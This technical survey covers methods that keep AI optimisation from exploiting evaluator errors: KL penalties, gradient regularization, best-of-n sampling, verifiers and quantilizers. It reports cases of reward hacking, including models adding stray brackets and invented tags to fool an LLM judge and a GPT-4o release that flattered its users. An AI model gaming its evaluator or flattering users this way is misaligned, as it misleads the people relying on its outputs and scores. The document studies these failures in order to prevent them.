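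Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a or b is related to the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule for how the highest true value that a search can reach is related to the amount of data. They assume that true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the base policy can then gain at most σ√(2K), and M comparisons can support a gain of at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)), where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt.

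The two bounds are equal when K is about ln(2pM), so the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If 2pM rises from a thousand to a million, the suggested divergence doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, and the largest possible gain rises by 41%. This result assumes normally distributed errors, and if the errors are heavy-tailed, a KL limit may give no protection.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true value and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true value reached by best-of-n closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, the square root explained 99.2% of the variance and a straight line in ln M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two, although the square root fit better for larger reward models. The researchers also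 tested reweighted samples from the base policy, which approximate the optimum of the penalised objective, but they did not train a language model by reinforcement learning.

The theory explains why the gains level off, but not why the true value falls. The evaluator in the proof gives the best possible estimate from the available comparisons, so additional search against it eventually stops helping but never lowers the true value. Real reward models don't give the best possible estimate, so a developer who followed the rule could still search past the point where the true value peaks.

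### Recipes without a KL penalty

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe for training them, dropped the KL penalty because this training changes a model's output far more than ordinary RLHF does. It also replaced the reward model, which it describes as prone to reward hacking (exploiting evaluator errors), with a rule that gives 1 point if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. When the rule is reliable, the policy has less need to stay close to the base policy.

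Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Experiments in *APO* (2025) with models that reason about images and text give some support to Kimi's choice. Training without the penalty gave better results at most stages, but performance later declined, while the run with the penalty kept improving.

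Removing the KL penalty is riskier when the evaluator is a learned model. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained a model to describe objects so that another model could identify them. Without the penalty, the reward was higher late in training, but the descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and did worse in the overall evaluation.

An exploit of this kind also reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, even agreeing with one who claimed to be God. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards during training. The new version did well on standard tests and trial users preferred it, although expert testers said it felt off. Flattery is common in human writing, so a KL penalty would probably have done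 little to prevent this.

Ackermann and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reliable and unreliable evaluators. They trained 0.5-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. One evaluator was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that each model answered correctly.

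| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse by 8 percentage points and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty, and adding the penalty raised its accuracy by more than 50 points. Without a penalty, the models learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which raised the judge's scores while true accuracy fell. Having the correct answer did not by itself make the judge reliable.

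### Gradient regularization

The last row of the table comes from a method that uses no base policy in its penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the evaluator's score, where a small change to the answer would change the score a lot. Their method looks for broad plateaus. If J is the average score and φ stands for the model's parameters, it maximises

J − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖²

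where ∇J is the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes as the parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument assumes that similar answers have similar true values. Under this assumption, if the evaluator gives two similar answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a plateau rarely produces such pairs, so the evaluator makes fewer of these errors on that policy's answers. The method estimates the penalty from the difference between two gradients, one computed at the current parameters and the other after moving them slightly along the first gradient. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

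Gradient regularization also did better than a KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models to follow general instructions, using preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano then judged how often the trained models' answers beat a set of reference answers. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 26.3% before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it was 16.9% with the KL penalty and 18.5% with gradient regularization. The advantage was larger when the reward model was less accurate. Because GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training labels and the final judgements, these win rates can't be used to detect exploits of its errors.

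Some of the benefit of gradient regularization probably doesn't come from preventing exploits, because it also improved results with the rule-based reward, where the answer check is nearly always right. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it reached 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues regard part of this difference as reward hacking, because the model without the penalty continued to improve on the easiest questions while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. But the rule scored those answers correctly, so the decline on the hardest questions didn't come from exploiting an error in the evaluator.

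The proof covers continuous actions chosen with normally distributed noise, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so similar answers need not have similar true values. An evaluator can also give similarly inflated scores to a wide range of answers, for instance if it overrates long answers of every kind. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but they warn that their method could encourage the exploit if it occurred.

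### Penalising only the doubtful samples

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, with the KL penalty applied to only about a tenth of the samples. Their method ranks each batch of images by the training reward and by two other reward models. An image's uncertainty is the difference between these rankings, so an image that beats 95% of the batch under the training reward but only 30% on average under the others has an uncertainty of 0.65. The method penalises the images with the highest uncertainty and leaves the others free to depart from the base policy. It also resets the base policy to the current model from time to time and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest.

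One task rewarded legible text in the image, and the other rewarded the correct number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, measured general quality.

| | Text accuracy | HPSv3, text task | Object accuracy | HPSv3, object task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
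| GARDO without the diversity reward | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Training without a penalty produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. A penalty on every image preserved quality but slowed learning. GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and kept most of the quality, although its HPSv3 score on the object task was below the original model's. Without the diversity reward, GARDO avoided only a little over 60% of the loss in quality on each task. That version included the resets, so the experiment doesn't show how much the selective penalty achieved alone.

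Some of the other quality measures in the GARDO paper come from the two additional reward models, so those measures are less independent than HPSv3. As in Bakshi and Bose's robot planner, comparing evaluators can't expose an error they all share.

A strong uniform penalty can suppress good results because they are rare, just as a rule against improbable moves would have excluded AlphaGo's move 37. He, Ye and colleagues trained the image model on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. After training with a uniform penalty, the model succeeded 9% of the time at β = 0.04 and 27% at β = 0.01. It succeeded 28% of the time with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

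## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest evaluator score. It doesn't change the model and has no penalty term. Only the limit on n keeps the search near the base policy, because outputs that the policy rarely produces will rarely be among the samples. This can limit exploitation of evaluator errors much better than a KL penalty does, but it becomes less effective as n increases.

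### The limit on each output

Suppose the base policy produces a certain output with probability p. Best-of-n can return this output only if it appears among the n samples. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than n·p. Whatever the evaluator's scores, no output becomes more than n times as probable as before. An exploit that the base policy produces once in ten thousand answers makes up at most 0.16% of best-of-16 answers. (A quantilizer, which samples at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base policy's outputs, has a similar cap.)

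The KL divergence from the base policy is limited too. Suppose that there are very many possible outputs, each of them improbable, and that no two have the same score. Take an output that outscores a fraction u of what the base policy produces. It wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so its density ratio is n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning outputs gives

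KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.62 nats for n = 100.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula becomes exact as the probability of every output approaches zero. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.02 nats for n = 100 and δ = one in a million. Long answers from a language model often have probabilities this low, unlike one-word answers.

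Both limits apply to a single selection. When a system selects again at every step, as Bakshi and Bose's robots did, the density ratios multiply. Two rounds of best-of-16 can make a sequence of actions 256 times as probable.

### The invented case with n samples

In the hypothetical case with one exploit in ten thousand, best-of-n returns an ordinary action only if all n samples are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.9^n. It returns the exploit if any sample is the exploit, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^n.

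| n | Good actions | Exploit | KL from base policy | KL bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 0.10% | 0.89 nats | 1.40 nats | 0.55 |
| 16 | 81.3% | 0.16% | 1.42 nats | 1.84 nats | 0.65 |
| 22 | 89.9% | 0.22% | 1.77 nats | 2.14 nats | 0.68 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.32 nats | 3.62 nats | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.65 nats | 5.91 nats | −8.6 |

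The true value of best-of-n sampling peaks at 0.68, with 22 samples. The best KL penalty reaches only 0.093 in the same case. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and returns the exploit 1% of the time, whereas the highest-scoring policy under a KL cap of 2.3 nats returns it 29% of the time.

Best-of-n does better here because it uses only the ranking of the scores, a property that *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. An exploit that scores 5 million would win no more often than one that scores 5, whereas under a KL penalty an exploit becomes more probable the higher it scores. Using only the ranking is a disadvantage when the exploit scores just 1.1, barely above the good actions. Best-of-n still picks it every time it appears and can't do better than 0.68, while a KL penalty with β = 0.2 achieves 0.79.

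### The sample budget as the only restraint

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the divergence is bounded only while the sample budget is fixed. Developers usually set the budget by what they can afford. Each time the price of a sample halves, the same money buys twice as many samples, which doubles the cap on the density ratio and adds about 0.69 nats to the KL bound. In the invented case, six halvings would raise the number of samples from 16 to 1,024 and lower the true value from 0.65 to −8.8.

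Tests at small n give little sign that performance will fall at larger n. A developer who tried every n up to 22 would see only improvement. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of answers hardly affects the result until n approaches 1/δ, so developers can't safely assume that improvement will continue beyond the largest n they tested.

### Coverage and evaluator error

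Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the best n depends on the evaluator and the base policy. They compare a method with some better policy π* and ask how far the method's true value falls short. Two quantities determine the answer. One is ε², the evaluator's mean squared error on the base policy's own answers. The other is coverage, the average density ratio of π* to the base policy, taken under π*:

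C = Σ π*(y)²/π₀(y)

When C is large, coverage is low because the base policy rarely gives the answers that π* prefers. Suppose the base policy is right with probability p, and π* gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the base policy. Then C = 1/p, so a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has C = 50.

Up to constant factors, they prove that the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

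R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of π*. The second term rises and is the cost of evaluator errors. It follows from the cap on the density ratio. The average error on the selected answers equals the base policy's average of (density ratio × error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of (average squared ratio × ε²). The ratio averages 1 and never exceeds n, so its average square is at most n.

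With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.04 for n = 16, 0.1 for n = 100, and 1 for n = 10,000, which is the whole range of rewards. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows at about this rate.

They show that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(C·ε²), however much it samples. Best-of-n can't always reach this limit, even with the ideal n. Its best guarantee shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so making the evaluator a thousand times more accurate reduces the guaranteed shortfall a hundredfold. This is because n must be large to find good answers but small to avoid exploiting the evaluator's errors. A well-chosen n is close to optimal, however, when the largest density ratio of π* is not much higher than the average, as is the case when answers are simply right or wrong.

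### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two purposes. It approximates the policy that maximises the evaluator's score minus β times the chi-squared divergence (defined as half the variance of the density ratio). In this policy, the density ratio of an answer with score r is

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The method draws n answers, uses their scores to estimate λ, and then goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its ratio. It returns the first one accepted.

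The shortfall is at most √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β, again up to constants. This bound doesn't depend on n, so once there are enough samples to approximate the policy, more samples can't push the true value below the guarantee. Setting β to ε/√C makes the bound proportional to √(C·ε²), the best that any method can guarantee.

In the invented case, the method's true value peaks at about 0.50, with β near 0.1. This peak is lower than the 0.68 of best-of-22 but much better than the true value of best-of-1,000. At this β, the method returns the exploit 0.5% of the time, however many samples it draws. But the true value is negative for any β below about 0.045, and setting β correctly requires knowing ε and C, which developers rarely do.

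Huang and colleagues tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, MATH, and mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer, using 8,192 samples and four reward models, listed in order of size.

| | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | Armo (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
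| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no search. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, so their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n would do about as well as the pessimistic method.

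Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much the theoretical weakness matters. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the selected answer to one from the base policy. By that measure, best-of-n with the right n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. They agree that too large an n does harm, and give a modified version of best-of-n whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

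Win rate suits chat assistants because people can compare two answers more easily than they can score either one. However, it ignores how bad the losing answers are. In the invented case, best-of-1,000 beats the base policy 86% of the time because it usually returns a good action, but the actions it returns have an average true value of −8.6.

### Softer selection and the choice of n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) examines ways to rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/β). A very large β gives the base policy, and a β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n. With many samples, the method approaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so it shares that optimum's strengths and weaknesses.

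Suppose a pool of 100 samples contains 90 ordinary actions, 9 good ones and the exploit. If the exploit scores 1.1 and β is 0.2, soft selection picks the exploit 15% of the time instead of always. If a tenth good action replaces the exploit, soft selection picks a good action 94% of the time. If the exploit scores 5, avoiding it requires a much larger β. Even at β = 1, soft selection picks the exploit 56% of the time, and it picks a good action only 23% of the time in the pool without an exploit.

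A second method, Best-of-Poisson, runs best-of-n with a random number of samples. Khalaf and colleagues show that it comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalised optimum when the scores are evenly distributed, and it has only one setting to tune.

They also present a theorem that, as n increases, the true value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which would let a developer increase n until the true value stops improving. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of answers are worth 0, the next 9.9% are worth 1, and the top 0.1% are worth 0, except the top one in a million, which are worth 1. The true value is then 0.95 at n = 50, 0.01 at n = 10,000 and above 0.99 at n = 10 million. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the curve changes direction no more often than the answers' true value does as their scores rise.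 This guarantees a single change of direction only if the answers' true value rises and then falls as their scores rise.

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a set of answers with both evaluator scores and true values. In one test, they made the evaluator wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 samples or more, the answers chosen by tuned soft selection had a true value about 10% higher than those chosen by ordinary best-of-n. In another test, they followed Gao and colleagues' design and trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one. Where the true value rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. Some of the small reward models were misleading at every n, so the best choice with those was not to search.

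Choosing n is difficult when searching helps little or not at all. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), best-of-256 with the OASST reward model lowered a Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy by 1.5 points, and the best n was 1. Two methods that estimated the most valuable n from logged answers typically chose 32 or 64 and made results worse in about three quarters of the trials. A more cautious rule, which searched only when the data showed a clear improvement, almost always chose a single sample.

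Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show why the turning point is hard to predict. They assume that the scores of right and wrong answers are each normally distributed and that right answers score higher on average. If the wrong answers' scores vary more, the highest score eventually belongs to a wrong answer. This happens at roughly

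n = e^(m²/2d²)

where m is the difference between the two averages and d is the difference between the two standard deviations. For m = 1, the formula gives 23 samples if d is 0.4 and about 3,000 if d is 0.25. Yano and colleagues estimate these quantities without labels by splitting the scores into two groups and assuming that the higher group is right. That assumption fails if the higher group consists of exploits.

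Declines in true value are uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question, and found few failures among the top-scoring answers, all in coding tasks. With 256 answers per question on mathematics problems, none of four reward models caused a clear decline when it received both the question and the answer. When the models received only the answers, one caused accuracy to peak at n = 4 and fall by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

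### Tests that accept wrong answers

In programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer, and sample until it accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this method in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with unit tests (checks that a program gives the right output for certain inputs). They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set to measure the true value. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

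Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the result. Let a be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system returns a random accepted answer, the chance that it returns a right one is

(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n)

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.2 and s = 0.28. The chance of returning a right answer is 20% with one sample, 58% with five and 71% with twenty, and it never exceeds 71.4%, however many samples are drawn. Unlike with selection by the highest score, this chance never falls as n grows.

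More samples can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1 and gave accepted wrong programs various penalties. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with free computing. Easy tasks produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs are wrong. For some models the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose slowly, and with lower penalties the best number of attempts was much higher.

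Better models make this problem smaller overall, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weak models. Both results can hold because strong models write fewer wrong programs. If a strong model were right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, Iyengar's acceptance rates would mean that about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs were wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. In several cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

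Adding more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Using the majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single judgement changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the same change added 4.8 points with 64 samples.

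### Exact checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so it has no exploits of this kind and a large departure from the base policy does no harm. A proof the model finds once in a million attempts is as good as one it finds every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which for p = 0.01 is 0.7% after 500 attempts. Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate falls much more slowly when an imperfect evaluator with normally distributed scores selects the answer, even if the evaluator favours right answers at every n.

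*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes complete proofs independently and checks each with Lean. On one set of problems, it solved 48 with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64 attempts and 93 with 2,048. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of software problems that a model solved, as judged by tests, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Selection by reward models or majority vote stopped improving after several hundred samples. Some of the software gain may come from incorrect programs that pass the tests.

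Iyengar drew thousands of samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that at least one answer was right for 98% of a set of MATH problems. Choosing the most common answer, a weak selection method, gave the right one for only about 43%. An exact checker could recover most of this difference, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that few tasks have one. Even a proof checker establishes only that a proof matches its formal statement, which may express the wrong theorem.

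## Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction of its base policy's actions. Like best-of-n sampling, it limits how much more probable an action can become than under the base policy, but its limit doesn't loosen with extra computing power. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in a 2016 paper, and MIRI's *New paper* summarises it. Taylor proved that if the base policy does little harm on average, a quantilizer does at most a fixed multiple of that harm on average, even when nobody knows which actions are harmful.

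### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by the evaluator's score and keeps the top ones, which together have probability q under the base policy. It samples from these in proportion to their base probabilities. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as probable as under the base policy, except that an action on the borderline gets whatever probability is left over. All other actions get probability zero. With q = 1, a quantilizer follows the base policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches a search that always takes the highest-scoring action that the base policy can produce.

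In practice, a developer can draw N samples from the base policy and pick one at random from the qN samples with the highest scores. This method multiplies an action's base probability by at most 1/q, and that limit holds exactly even when N is small. An action with base probability p appears N·p times among the samples on average, and each sample has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the action's final probability is at most p/q. If N is 1/q, only the top sample qualifies, and the method is the same as best-of-N. Increasing N with q fixed brings the method closer to a true quantilizer without changing the limit.

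### The bound on expected cost

Suppose each action a has a cost c(a), which is unknown but never negative. Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution and π₀ for the base policy. Since Q(a) is at most π₀(a)/q,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π₀(a)·c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the base policy's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof does not use the evaluator's scores, so the bound holds however wrong they are.

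A quantilizer achieves the highest average score of any policy that guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base policy's, for every possible cost. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as probable as the base policy does, and all the cost falls on that action, the policy exceeds this bound. A policy that guarantees the bound must therefore keep each action's probability at or below 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer maximizes the average score within that limit by raising the best-scoring actions to the full 1/q times their base probability until the probabilities sum to 1.

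This is also why a quantilizer samples instead of always taking a particular action, such as the one at the 99th percentile. That would put all the probability on one action, whose density ratio may be enormous. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that methods that take the single action with the highest weighted sum of score and similarity to demonstrations have the same problem. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, chooses its moves by a rule of this kind.

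### The invented case with a quantilizer

In the case with one exploit in ten thousand, the exploit and the good actions together make up exactly a tenth of the base policy. The last column gives the true value of best-of-n with n = 1/q.

| q | Good actions | Exploit | Average score | True value | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 0.02% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
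| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.04 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 10% | 1.40 | −9.1 | −8.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | −100 | −63 |

The quantilizer's true value peaks at 0.90, compared with 0.68 for best-of-n sampling with the best n and 0.093 for the best KL penalty. Like best-of-n, the quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, so a higher-scoring exploit would raise the average score in the table and change nothing else.

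At q = 0.1, the quantilizer does better than best-of-10, although both have a maximum density ratio of 10. Best-of-10 returns an ordinary action 35% of the time, while the quantilizer never does because it excludes every action below the cut-off. At smaller values of q, both methods have plenty of good actions to choose from, and best-of-n is slightly safer because its samples sometimes don't include the exploit.

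A developer wouldn't know that q = 0.1 was best, but a moderate mistake does little harm here. The true value is 0.80 at q = 0.05 and 0.45 at q = 0.2.

In this case, a 0.1-quantilizer that also excluded the top 0.1% of the base policy would do even better, because it would take only good actions. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a LessWrong discussion, considers this change. One reply explains that the standard quantilizer guards against errors anywhere in the ranking, whereas cutting off the top can be best if the evaluator's errors grow fast enough as scores rise. If harmful actions remain after the cut, they become more likely. Sampling only between the 90th and 99th percentiles makes each remaining action 11.1 times as probable as under the base policy, instead of 10 times.

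### What the guarantee requires

The theorem's bound is a multiple of the base policy's expected cost, so it is useful only if that cost is known to be small. Even if a thousand actions sampled from the base policy all prove harmless, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and a 0.01-quantilizer could then do harm 30% of the time. Such tests also don't bound the expected cost unless there is a limit to how bad a single action can be.

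A quantilizer can increase harm that the base policy already does. If people take an exploit 5% of the time and the evaluator scores it highly, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it half the time. Any mismatch between people's behavior and a learned imitation of it adds to the risk.

The harm must also be a cost, not the loss of a hidden benefit. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100, averaging zero. If the evaluator favours the −100 half, a 0.5-quantilizer gets −100 every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

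Finally, a modest improvement on the base policy has to be enough. If people succeed at a task once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the harm it causes could then be a million times theirs. Another reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* argues that a system can't cure cancer while restricting itself to things that people are likely to do, because people almost never cure cancer.

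Carey worked out how the guarantee depends on what the evaluator misses. In this analysis, the true value of an action is its score plus a hidden part, and the hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The assumption is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in the demonstrations. If the hidden part never exceeds c for any action, a quantilizer's true value is at least

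average score − [k + (1 − q)·c]/q

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the deduction rises from 0.1 to 0.55 when c rises from 0 to 0.05. Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee, because they can offset hidden harms in the demonstrations, and the quantilizer then makes those harms more common.

When such an upper limit exists, a quantilizer has the best guarantee of any policy. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but has a limit on how bad it can be, either pure imitation or always taking the top-scoring action has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If there is no limit in either direction, only pure imitation guarantees anything.

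### Choosing q

Stuart Armstrong, who also analysed the design, described how a poor choice of q can make a quantilizer fail. Quantilizers work when high-scoring actions with low costs greatly outnumber those with high costs. Even then, a q that is too large admits many mediocre actions, as at 0.5 in the table, and a q that is too small leaves mostly high-cost ones. If every high-scoring action has a high cost, no value of q helps, and the developer needs a better evaluator.

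Armstrong also considered a cut-off that keeps every action that scores close to the maximum, instead of a fixed share of the base policy. This excludes mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the invented case, only the exploit scores within 10% of the maximum of 5, so the system would take it every time. Armstrong suggested using this cut-off for tasks that have a maximum possible score and at least one safe way of reaching it, such as making a single paperclip. With scores capped at 1, the good actions and the exploit would tie for the maximum, and the true value would again be 0.90.

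The evaluator's scores don't show when q is too small. In the table, the average score rises at every step while the true value collapses. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned but also increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen proposed setting q according to the evaluator's measured reliability. Using examples kept out of training, a developer can estimate an upper limit on the evaluator's average error over the base policy's own actions. In the simplest version, which Taylor had also analysed, the evaluator overrates these actions by at most k on average. A quantilizer's true value is then at least its average score minus k/q, and the developer picks the q that makes this guarantee highest. If the guarantee is negative for every q, the system should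 do nothing.

In the invented case, the exploit has a score of 5 and a true value of −100, so the average overestimate k is 105 × 0.0001 = 0.0105. The guarantee at q = 0.1 is 1.004 − 0.105 ≈ 0.90, which equals the true value at that q. The best q remains 0.1 for any estimate of k between 0.0004 and 0.1, so the developer doesn't need a precise figure. But even if no action can be overrated by more than 105, the developer needs more than 3,100 tests without a single error to show with 95% confidence that k is below 0.1.

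Gillen's full method replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible true values. In a toy example with 40 policies, the best q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the measure of reliability improved. Sometimes the best policy was not exactly a quantilizer, because it also gave less probability to the top of the ranking, where the estimates were noisiest.

Tom Everitt and colleagues derived a cut-off for a different setting in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent can stay in any state and observes a reward between 0 and 1 there, but a small share ε of the states are corrupt, meaning that the observed reward is false. The agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √ε. They assume high rewards are common enough that these states make up at least a share √ε of the total.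 At most a share ε/√ε = √ε of them can then be corrupt, so the average true reward is at least (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this lower bound is 0.94, whereas an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may get almost no true reward.

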